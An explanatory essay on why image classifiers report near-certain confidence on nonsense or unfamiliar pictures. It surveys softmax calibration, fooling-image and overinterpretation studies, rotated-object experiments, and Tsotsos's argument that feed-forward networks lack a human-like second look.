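# Why image classifiers are confident about nonsense, and whether they lack a human ability to notice confusion

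## What a classifier's confidence measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "jellyfish", "school bus" or "dragonfly". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Along with its label, a network outputs a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence, that looks like a probability. On ordinary photographs, confidence is a rough guide to whether the label is right. On strange pictures, it can be close to 1 even when the label is absurd. Researchers disagree about why this happens and about whether people have a safeguard that the networks lack.

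*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical case. ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled an unaltered picture of the photosphere, the glowing outer layer of the sun, as "jellyfish" with 99% confidence. The network had learned from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. "Photosphere" is not one of them, so every label the network could give was wrong. It also labelled a picture of verdigris, the green crust on old copper, as "jigsaw puzzle" with 99% confidence.

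To build this set of pictures, called ImageNet-O, the researchers took a larger collection, removed everything that belonged to the 1,000 classes, kept the images on which ResNet-50 was highly confident and then chose 2,000 of them by hand. Because the images were selected this way, they cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are. But the errors are not unique to ResNet-50. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, separated these images from ordinary ones hardly better than chance.

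### From picture to percentage

A colour photograph enters ResNet-50 as roughly 150,000 numbers, which record the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, transforms them and passes the results on. ResNet-50 is a feed-forward network, meaning that information travels only from input to output. The last layer computes one weighted sum per class, called the class's logit. This raw score can be any number, positive or negative.

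A function called the softmax then turns the logits into percentages. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the softmax value of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, then divides each result by their total so that they sum to one. The label is the class with the largest value, and that value is the confidence.

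If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the softmax values are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting 100 from every logit gives −98, −99 and −100. This divides each exponential and their total by $e^{100}$, so the factor cancels and the percentages stay the same.

Suppose that a logit of 2 meant "a decent match" and a logit of −98 meant "nothing like it". In the second case no class would fit the picture, yet the softmax would give the same output. Whether the overall level of a real network's logits indicates how well any class fits is an empirical question. If it does, the softmax discards that information.

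Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, and the exponential makes it sensitive to their size. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top value from 67% to 87%. With 1,000 classes, one logit needs to be only 11.5 higher than the rest, if the rest are equal, to produce 99% confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes much of the problem to this sensitivity. It reports that a classifier trained on handwritten digits identified random noise as a particular digit with an average confidence of 91%.

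### The closed list

The softmax values always add up to 100% across the classes on the list. Each value estimates how likely one class is, assuming that the picture shows one of these 1,000 things. No output of the network measures whether it recognises the picture at all. The network is like a student who must spread 100 points over the options in a multiple-choice test with no "none of the above", even when a question is in a language the student cannot read.

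A network's output can come close to indicating ignorance if it spreads the probability evenly, with 0.1% for each of 1,000 classes. But this happens when the logits are equal, which is different from all of them being low. Low confidence also doesn't always mean that the picture is unfamiliar. Given a blurred photograph of a terrier, a network might sensibly split the probability evenly between "Norwich terrier" and "Norfolk terrier", even though it is familiar with that kind of picture. The largest softmax value therefore combines uncertainty about which known class is correct with uncertainty about whether any of them is.

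It is therefore a little unclear what the 99% for the photosphere is a probability of. If we assume the picture shows one of the 1,000 classes, "jellyfish" may even be a reasonable pick. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that images from unlisted classes should produce low confidence, and they are surely right for any practical use. But that is an additional requirement, because the network's output only measures how likely each listed class is relative to the others.

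### Calibration and ranking

Even on pictures that do belong to the list, "the confidence is good" can mean two things. One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Collect 100 pictures that a classifier labels with 80% confidence. If 80 of the labels are right, the classifier is calibrated at that level, and if only 60 are right it is overconfident by 20 points. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

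$$P(\text{label is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Researchers use the expected calibration error to measure how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy. They sort its answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. For example, if half the answers have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 55% accuracy, the gaps are 10 and 5 points and the expected calibration error is 7.5 points.

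Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The study dates from 2017, and its findings may not hold for later networks.

Much of the excess confidence turned out to be easy to remove with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number chosen on pictures held back from training. Dividing by 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the top probability from 67% to 51%. The classes stay in the same order, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares newer families of models with and without this correction, because a general excess or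 shortage of confidence can hide other differences between them.

Calibration doesn't help much with the photosphere, because Guo and colleagues assume that the pictures used for correction and testing come from the same source. A network can be perfectly calibrated on ImageNet photographs and still output 99% confidence in a wrong label when shown the sun, since calibration is an average over pictures like those in ImageNet.

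Confidence is good in the other sense, ranking, if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual figures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means the ranking is no better than chance, and 100% means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

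Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, and good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 50% because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Another classifier might report 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is very poor, but its AUROC is 100%, and anyone who knew to put the cut-off between 98% and 99% could catch every error.

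Real networks tend towards the second pattern. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was 86% confident on average when it misread a digit, but its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97%. On two harder sets of small photographs, average confidence in wrong answers was 80% for the first set and 66% for the second, with AUROCs of 93% and 87%.

A high AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare, though. The digit classifier erred on only 1.7% of its test pictures, so if even a small share of its right answers have fairly low confidence, they can outnumber the errors. Averaged over different cut-offs, a little under half of the answers the detector flagged were wrong. That is far better than the 1.7% that random flagging would achieve, but it still means many false alarms.

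### Three ways to go wrong

Discussions of confident error often group together failures that have little in common. The simplest is a mistake on a familiar kind of picture, such as labelling a Norwich terrier "Norfolk terrier". The correct label is one of the classifier's options, the training data included many similar pictures, and calibration and AUROC apply directly, as described so far.

An adversarial example is a picture that a network labeled correctly until someone deliberately altered it slightly to change the label. The alteration is often too small for a person to see. An ordinary score for spotting errors may be of little use here, because whoever searches for the alteration can also search for one that keeps the confidence high. Hendrycks and Gimpel left the detection of such images to a separate work. The title *Natural Adversarial Examples* uses the term somewhat loosely,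 since the photographs were not altered, only selected because a network failed on them. In a later version, Hendrycks and colleagues mostly describe the pictures as "adversarially filtered", which is clearer.

Other inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data contained nothing of their kind. Examples include the photosphere, random noise, and the fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which are unrecognizable to people but can still receive 99.99% confidence. Most of these inputs have no correct label on the classifier's list, so the relevant measure is whether confidence falls, rather than accuracy.

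A classifier's confidence often does fall on unfamiliar images, but by less than one would like. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit classifier letters in printed typefaces, its average confidence was 92%, though it was more confident about a real digit than a letter in 85% of random pairings (an AUROC of 85%). A network trained on ten classes of everyday objects averaged 72% confidence on photographs of unrelated scenes, with an AUROC of 95%. How well softmax confidence flags unfamiliar images depends heavily on how the images were chosen. Nobody had picked the letters or scenes for being hard, but researchers did pick the images in ImageNet-O that way, and on those the same kind of score did about as well as guessing for some networks.

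The border between an ordinary mistake and an unfamiliar input is not sharp either. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) placed 3D computer models of 30 road objects at random angles and distances and showed the images to Inception-v3, a classifier from Google. The classifier labeled a school bus seen from the front as "school bus" with full confidence. In odd poses, it labeled the bus a "garbage truck" with 99% confidence and a "punching bag" with 100%. "School bus" is one of the classifier's categories, but the training photographs rarely show a bus tipped over in mid-air, and the researchers class these views as out-of-distribution.

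For the median object, the classifier labeled only about 3% of random poses correctly. The test was hard because many poses put the object far from the camera. The classifier's confidence was typically 41% when the label was right and 21% when it was wrong. The punching bag is an extreme exception, since most of the errors came with low confidence. Collections of striking examples tend to leave out these low-confidence errors.

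### Judging one's own judgement

Comparing classifiers with people requires a measure of self-monitoring, which means judging whether one's own interpretation is likely to be right. Psychologists usually measure it by asking two questions in a row. For example, a volunteer briefly watches a cloud of moving dots and presses a key to say whether it drifted left or right, which is a first-order judgement about the stimulus. She then rates how sure she is that she pressed the correct key, perhaps from 1 to 4, which is a second-order judgement about her first one.

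After a few hundred trials, the experimenter can check whether a participant's confidence ratings are too high or too low overall, and whether they are higher on the trials she got right. The first check measures calibration and the second measures ranking, for which experimenters can use a version of the AUROC. Errors tend to be easier to spot on easy tasks, so careful experimenters adjust the difficulty until everyone gets a similar share right. Similarly, across Hendrycks and Gimpel's three image sets, the classifiers' AUROC fell as the error rate rose.

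It seems too generous to say that a digit classifier monitors itself rather well because it has an AUROC of 97%. Its confidence comes from the same calculation as its label, and no later step checks the result. But on the simplest account of the dot experiment, the volunteer also bases her confidence on the evidence that decided which key she pressed, and a good score alone can't show that she made a separate check. Like the classifier, she must choose from a closed list, in her case "left" or "right", and she is never asked whether she saw any dots. The experiment therefore tests how well people catch ordinary mistakes, not how they notice that none of the available answers fits, as in the jellyfish example.

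One explanation of the jellyfish error is that networks lack the self-monitoring that lets a person notice that a scene makes no sense and look again. Another is that, because of how classifiers are built mathematically and trained, their confidence can keep growing as inputs move away from the training data. Other researchers argue that the network does contain a warning signal, somewhere in its logits or inner layers, but that its reported confidence leaves the signal out. Still others argue that human and machine vision may differ less than the error suggests, because people shown a nonsense picture can often tell which label the machine gave it.

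## Confident labels for images that show nothing recognisable

All four explanations have to account for the same few experiments, most of them published between 2014 and 2020. Researchers accept the results but disagree about their cause. The networks in those experiments are now old, and some findings hold up better than others on newer ones.

### Evolving pictures to raise a score

In the best-known experiment, Nguyen and colleagues bred fooling images for two networks. LeNet had learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, and misread fewer than 1% of test digits. AlexNet, a design from 2012, had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 1.3 million photographs.

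The researchers made the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the picture with the highest softmax value so far for each class. At each step, the program randomly changes one of the stored pictures and runs the result through the network. If the changed picture gets a higher softmax value for some class than the picture stored for that class, it replaces the stored one. The program selects pictures only by these values, so a picture can be kept even if it doesn't look like anything to a person.

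Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of building a picture. In the first, the program gives each pixel a random colour and then changes the pixels independently, so the results look like television static. In the second, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position. One change to the network affects the whole picture, which produces patterns such as stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used this second method to breed recognisable pictures by picking the images they liked, and AlexNet's label often fitted the name the visitor had chosen. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their own program would produce recognisable pictures too.

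For each of the ten digits, the program needed fewer than 50 generations to find static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for both static and patterns, and the pictures looked nothing like digits.

AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.6%, although for 45 classes the program found static that scored 99% or more. Patterned images fooled it far more effectively, with a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, close to AlexNet's confidence in real photographs. The researchers also calculated directly which pixel changes would raise a class's score and made those changes step by step. This produced a third kind of mostly unrecognisable picture, again with 99.99% confidence.

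The patterned images shared features with the objects they were labelled as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, the networks' confidence usually fell a little. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned small and medium-sized features of objects more than their overall structure, since endless buttons should make a picture look less like a remote control.

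The program did worst on the many breeds of dog and cat in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. AlexNet was trained on many images of dogs and cats, so it may have learned those classes better. Or the softmax may be responsible, because a pattern that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" probably also raises the one for "Blenheim spaniel", leaving little gap between them. The first explanation suggests that more training data would help, and the second suggests that more classes would.

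Like the images in ImageNet-O, these pictures were selected for high scores, so the percentages measure how easily someone can find a fooling image, not how often one would turn up by accident.

### Transfer, ensembles and retraining

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether each fooling image exploits an accident in one network's training. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting values, evolved patterned images against one and showed them to the other. With ImageNet, the two networks agreed on the label for 64% of the images, and for 6% they agreed with at least 99% confidence each. With digits, the figures were 46% and 27%. Agreement fell to around 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. Random agreement among 1,000 classes would be about 0.1%, so networks trained on the same photographs do respond to some of the same features in these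 images. But very high confidence often depended on the particular network the images were evolved against.

This suggests averaging several networks as a defence. The researchers evolved images against the average of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, which is very similar to AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the program had found images that scored at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%. Averaging therefore made fooling harder but didn't prevent it, though an ensemble containing two such similar networks is not the hardest possible test.

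Another defence is to train the network to recognise fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for these images, filled it with pictures that had fooled the first network, trained a new network on the enlarged set and ran the evolutionary program again. This did not help with digits. After 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, the program still found new ones that the latest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

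The same idea worked fairly well for ImageNet. The researchers gave the extra class 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and the median confidence reached by evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect it worked better here than for handwritten digits because computer-generated patterns are easy to distinguish from photographs but hard to distinguish from digits, which are just a few strokes on a plain background.

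A follow-up test supports this reading. When the researchers gave the retrained network 70 of the recognisable Picbreeder pictures, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect a style of computer-generated image, whether or not the image showed anything. This helps against an attacker who uses the same generator, but it falls far short of noticing that a picture makes no sense. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for the confident labels is that these classifiers learn to separate classes without learning what pictures in general look like.

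### Fooling images for newer networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both kinds of evolution on AlexNet and on two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They also introduced a simpler attack that starts with a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class goes up. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes and the number of pictures the program could try per class.

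| Network | Patterns, 2,000 tries | Patterns, 50,000 tries | Static, 8,000 tries | Static, 50,000 tries | Few pixels on black, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 81.8% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet results with the smaller budgets are close to the original study's 88.1% and 21.6%, which supports both sets of results. But with more tries, static fools AlexNet almost perfectly, so ImageNet networks seemed to resist static in 2014 largely because the search was too short.

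The later networks were not consistently harder to fool. ResNet-50 was harder to fool than AlexNet with patterns, but ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool with static. The pixel-by-pixel attack worked on all three, and the final pictures were black except for 1% to 4% of their pixels. AlexNet's mean confidence in these pictures was 75% and ResNet-50's was 80%, both well below the medians, so the attack did poorly on a minority of classes. ViT-B/16's mean confidence was 99%.

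Gupta and colleagues also tried retraining with a fooling class, with mixed results. On ResNet-50, the median confidence for static fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but for patterns it rose from 51.6% to 60.1%. The pixel-by-pixel attack, with its budget tripled, still reached medians of 97% or more on all three retrained networks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers little protection, which seems too strong. They retrained just the last layer, which can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network. This test can't show whether the drop from 88.1% to 11.7% that Nguyen and colleagues found would carry over to later designs.

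ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, so calling it state of the art, as the paper does, is generous. Still, fooling images clearly did not disappear with the move from AlexNet to deeper networks and transformers. A separate detector for unfamiliar pictures may not catch them either. *In or Out?* (2023) tests such detectors on very simple artificial images and reports that some caught most single-colour pictures but completely failed on plain black ones.

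Unlike a standard classifier, CLIP, the best-known image-text model, has no fixed set of classes. It turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. This score is a similarity, not a probability, and even a good caption for a real picture scores only about 0.3.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) reasoned that the unused range above 0.3 left room for an artificial image to outscore real ones. They optimised a single image to match the titles of ten famous paintings. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles, while the artificial image, which is unrecognisable, scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten. A CLIP-based image search for any of these titles, such as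 "Mona Lisa", would rank it above the real painting.

Ordinary random noise did not have this effect. It scored at most 0.18 on the ten titles and 0.28 on the caption "Random noise image", so CLIP matched it correctly once that caption was available. But the optimised image scored only 0.24 on the noise caption, less than half its score on any of the paintings. Giving a model a noise label therefore helps with accidental nonsense but not, or not reliably, with optimised nonsense. The optimised image also scored nearly the same on all ten titles, whereas a classifier that labels an image "jellyfish" with 99% confidence picks out one wrong answer. The harm here is that the image outranks the right picture in many searches.

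Freiberger and colleagues found that newer image-text models are also vulnerable. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports that optimised pictures can inflate CLIP's scores even when they must also keep a decent visual quality. For captions naming famous artworks, the gain averaged 42.7%. Converting the optimised pictures to grey cut their scores by 63% on average, against 8.5% for pictures that had not been optimised. The inflated match apparently depends on fragile colour detail, and a detector that uses this reached an accuracy of up to 91%.

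### Confidence from a twentieth of the pixels

Fooling images are artificial from the start. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead removed almost everything from real photographs and still got confident labels from classifiers. They call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person.

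Their method looks for a smallest set of pixels that is enough to keep the network confident. If $x_S$ is the picture $x$ with every pixel outside the set $S$ blanked out, and $f_c$ is the softmax value of the predicted class $c$, then $S$ has to satisfy

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$, such as 0.99. To find $S$, the program repeatedly blanks the pixel whose loss reduces confidence the least, until only the most important pixels are left.

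The researchers first used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. On average, less than 5% of a picture's 1,024 pixels, or about 50 scattered dots, was enough for 99% confidence. When the researchers kept only the top 5% of pixels in every test picture, a small ResNet was right 92.5% of the time, the same as on the full pictures, and its average confidence was slightly higher. Four people shown pictures reduced in this way named them correctly 19% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on the full pictures.

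According to Carter and colleagues, the dots differ from fooling images because they are genuine evidence. They come unaltered from the photograph, and similar patterns occur with the same class throughout the dataset. To show this, the researchers trained new networks on only the remaining 5% of each training picture. These networks labelled new pictures, reduced in the same way, almost as accurately as ordinary networks label whole ones. If the dots were only a quirk of one badly calibrated network, the new networks should have learned little from them.

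However, the choice of pixels could itself give away the answer, because the first network had seen the whole photograph and the program kept the pixels that best supported that network's answer. To avoid revealing the true label, the researchers always used the predicted one, but over 90% of the predictions were correct, so this doesn't remove the worry.

Their control experiment kept a random 5% of pixels instead, so the selection could not leak information about the class. Networks trained on those pictures were still right 50% to 54% of the time, against 10% for guessing. So even a random 5% of the pixels carries real information about the class that people would struggle to use. It is less certain how much of the remaining gap up to 92% also comes from real evidence.

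On ImageNet, the classifier Inception-v3 needed on average 9% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of those pixels lay near the border, away from the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. These examples are less mysterious than scattered dots, since bamboo is a sensible reason to guess "panda", but 90% confidence is odd when so little of the panda is visible.

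Averaging several networks made overinterpretation milder, meaning that the averaged classifier needed more pixels to stay confident. Randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing also made it milder. A network trained to resist adversarial examples still showed the problem.

Large modern classifiers also seem to need very little of a picture. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for a small set of pixels that was enough to reproduce the original label from each of 15 classifiers. The largest, EVA Giant, has about a billion parameters and needed 5.4% of the picture on average. Three ConvNeXt models needed 5% to 8%, older ResNets around 14%, and Inception models about 24%.

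Kelly and colleagues' figures shouldn't be compared directly with those from the earlier work by Carter and colleagues, because the two studies used different searches and conditions. Kelly and colleagues required only that the top label stay the same, even if its confidence was very low. Inception-v3 still needed 24% of the picture in their test, whereas Carter and colleagues needed only 9% to reach 90% confidence, a harder condition. Within the newer study, there is a fairly clear trend for bigger models to need fewer pixels. But the study didn't include a test with people, so some of the small pixel sets may well show a recognisable piece of the object.

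The two studies also disagree about whether wrong answers depend on fewer pixels than right ones. Carter and colleagues found that they do, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors. Kelly and colleagues found that wrong answers depend on slightly more. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the number of pixels a label depends on is a doubtful guide to whether the label is right.

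### Familiar objects in unusual poses

A classifier can also fail on pictures that people recognise at once, like the tumbling school bus. Inception-v3 mislabelled the objects in nearly all the random poses that Alcorn and colleagues tried. In ordinary views, it labelled 83% of the pictures correctly, with an average confidence of 78%, so poor 3D models of the objects did not cause the errors.

The classifier wrongly applied 797 of its 1,000 possible labels to at least one of the 30 objects with at least 70% confidence. The median object received 240 different wrong labels at that confidence. Turning an object just 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the classifier had labelled correctly was sometimes enough to cause an error.

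AlexNet and ResNet-50 also misclassified over 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. Such a high overlap is expected if each classifier gets almost every random pose wrong. YOLOv3 also misclassified 75.5% of these poses, which is more informative because it is built to locate objects in a scene and was trained on different photographs. Training on the odd poses did not help much with new objects of the same class, so a network trained on one overturned bus could still misclassify another.

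*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on 51 objects against a blank background. Each model had to choose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%. Five strong image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects.

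Part of that gap exists because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated views from those that another classifier, EfficientNet, had misread. On the views EfficientNet had read correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80%, which is better but still well short of people. The problem seems to have shrunk since 2019. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, compared with roughly 97% for Inception-v3 in the earlier experiment, though the many distant objects made that experiment harder.

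The models had to pick one of two labels, so the test measured only their accuracy. It shows that newer classifiers still mislabel rotated objects, but not whether they do so with 99% or 100% confidence, as in the school bus example.

Models that take both images and text varied widely on the same rotated pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about as well as people. GPT-4o scored 84.8% and SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, scored 84.0%, both ahead of every pure image classifier in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, and Claude 3 Opus, at 45.8%, did no better than chance. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Gemini's score shows that the difficulty other models had with these poses is not a fixed limit of machine vision.

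## The view that networks lack a check people have

John Tsotsos, a computer scientist who studies vision at York University in Toronto, argued that networks lack the human ability to notice confusion and look again. He made this argument after he and two colleagues pasted an image of an elephant into a photograph of a living room.

### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers displayed only boxes that scored above 0.5. Unlike a classifier, a detector can leave part of a scene unlabelled.

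The researchers cut the elephant out of another photograph, along its outline, and pasted it into the living room at one position after another. The detector, one of the strongest available at the time, missed the elephant completely in several positions and labelled it a chair in one. Its score for a pasted object could also change sharply between positions. The elephant also affected how the detector handled objects that it didn't overlap. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector missed a cup or a book, or labelled a chair as a couch.

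An elephant in a living room is a contrived example, so the researchers also paired photographs at random and moved an object from one to the other. When they added a keyboard to a picture of hot dogs, the detector found the keyboard but relabelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. Copying an object elsewhere in the same picture could also cause errors. In one case, the detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote". The researchers ranked the altered pictures by how many new categories appeared, so the examples they printed are not typical.

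To find out how common the changes were, they took 29 pictures and moved a pasted object across each one in steps of five pixels. At every position, they paired the original boxes with boxes of the same category in the altered picture and calculated a match score:

$$S = \frac{\text{total overlap of the paired boxes}}{\max(n_{\text{altered}} - 1,\ n_{\text{original}})}$$

The overlap of a pair is 1 if the boxes coincide and 0 if they don't touch. The two $n$s are the numbers of boxes in the altered and original pictures, and subtracting one accounts for the pasted object's own box. If the original picture has four boxes and pasting in the elephant removes one without changing the others, $S$ is 3/4. A placement counts as affected if $S$ is below a chosen threshold.

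| Placements counted | Affected, threshold 0.5 | Affected, threshold 0.95 | Affected, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

The strictest threshold includes changes that hardly matter. If one edge of a 50-pixel-wide box moves by a single pixel, the overlap drops to 98% and the pair fails. The 0.5 column is more informative, but the paper also describes the threshold as a minimum overlap for each pair, which leaves it a little unclear how much of a scene had to change.

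At that threshold, about one placement in five changed the detection of other objects. Some of those changes were correct, because a detector should stop reporting a cup that is hidden behind an elephant. The better measure of interference at a distance is the share of placements that had an effect without covering anything, which was 4.5% and would ideally be zero.

When the researchers repeated the count without requiring paired boxes to have the same category, the figure fell from 20.6% to 15.9%. Most of the changes were therefore boxes that vanished, appeared or moved, rather than objects that kept their box but got a new label. The statistics also don't include the scores of the wrong labels, so they show that detectors are unstable in odd scenes, but not how often they are confidently wrong.

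### The argument from the double take

Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* gives Tsotsos's explanation of the errors. The argument has roughly six steps:

1. A person gets one very brief glimpse of a circle and a square, one red and the other blue, and then has to name the colour of the square.
2. After a single glimpse, she is likely to mix up the two colours.
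3. She is also likely to realise that she is confused and to ask for another look.
4. On the second look, she knows to attend only to the colour of the square.
5. In a feed-forward network, an early error carries through to the end. By the last layers, any feature anywhere in the picture can interfere with any output.
6. The network cannot go back to find the error, so its best guess from the first pass becomes its answer.

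Tsotsos describes the human visual system in the first person: "I have to go backwards to see where I might have made an error." According to the article, a network that could do this would also need a way to decide when a second look is worthwhile. That makes it harder to build and train than a feed-forward network.

Steps 5 and 6 are a fair description of the detectors in the experiment. Step 3 attributes self-monitoring to people, but the article cites no experiment for it, and it is not obvious how reliably people notice their own misperceptions. Step 4 depends on somebody having asked the person about the square, so she knows where to look again. The detectors had to label everything in the scene without being told which part mattered.

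### How a return pass would work

Tsotsos had been developing selective tuning, a theory of the second look, for decades before the elephant experiment. The theory starts from the problem of how a brain of limited size can process a picture.

*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (Tsotsos, 2017) considers how to find a pattern in a picture without hints about its location, like looking for a hexagon of stars in the night sky. In the worst case, any subset of the pixels might form the pattern. A picture with $P$ pixels has $2^P$ subsets, which is over a billion for 30 pixels. If the system considers only compact regions, the number of candidates grows roughly as $P^{1.5}$, which is about 164 for 30 pixels.

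Brains and many artificial networks make this saving with layers that get smaller towards the top. Each unit combines signals from a patch of the layer below, so a unit near the top responds to a large part of the picture. But signals mix on the way up. A unit that responds to an elephant also receives signals from the elephant's surroundings, and signals from two separate objects can meet in the same unit. Tsotsos calls these the context problem and the crosstalk problem.

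Selective tuning uses a return pass to separate the signals again. Before a picture appears, the system can use knowledge of the task to prepare, for example by suppressing locations that don't matter. The picture then passes upwards once, and processing stops if that is enough for the task. Otherwise, a signal travels back down from the unit in the top layer that responded most strongly. At each layer, it selects the inputs that produced the response and suppresses their neighbours. The picture then passes upwards again with less interference, and the cycle can repeat. According to *Attentional Modulation and Selection*, the feedback identifies which neurons took part in a decision.

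Starting the return pass at the top matters because a search that begins at the bottom and follows the strongest response at each layer can miss the unit that responded most strongly overall. Starting from that unit limits the search to inputs connected to it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues give an example of the interference that a return pass is supposed to remove. A detector labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't change the label. When the researchers also blanked every pixel inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The detector could recognise the cat, but pixels that weren't part of the cat changed the label.

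This is probably the best evidence in the paper for Tsotsos's view, because the researchers did by hand roughly what the return pass should do automatically. But they already knew which pixels belonged to the cat. A return pass would start from the strongest response, "zebra", and trace the pixels that produced it, which might include the misleading ones. The second pass might still correct the label, but the example can't show that it would, and the paper leaves building and testing such a mechanism to future work.

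The theory also differs from the double-take argument in what triggers the second pass, which in the 2017 paper is the task. Sorting a clear picture into a broad category takes one upward pass, while finding an object's exact position requires the return pass, even if the viewer was never confused. *Feed-forward visual processing suffices for coarse localization* describes the same division and supports it for finding objects. As its full title states, one pass is enough for a rough position, but a precise position in a demanding scene needs feedback. *Bridging Cognitive Programs and Machine Learning* (2018) lists searching a scene as another task that may take several passes, with attention moving between them.

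In Tsotsos's account, an executive controller decides which passes to run. *Cognitive programs* proposes a design for one, explicitly as a hypothesis. A controller could respond to signs of confusion as well as to the demands of the task, and the argument in Quanta requires that it does. But a brain could have the whole return mechanism and still be poor at noticing its own mistakes.

### Hard pictures take the brain longer

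There is good evidence that the brain makes more than one upward pass on difficult pictures. Kar and colleagues (2019) first looked for pictures that primates recognise easily and AlexNet, a feed-forward network, does not. They tested 88 people and two monkeys on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, some of them cluttered, distorted or partly hidden. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose between two objects. They gave AlexNet the same choices and found 266 "challenge" pictures on which the primates did much better than AlexNet and 149 "control" pictures on which they did about equally well.

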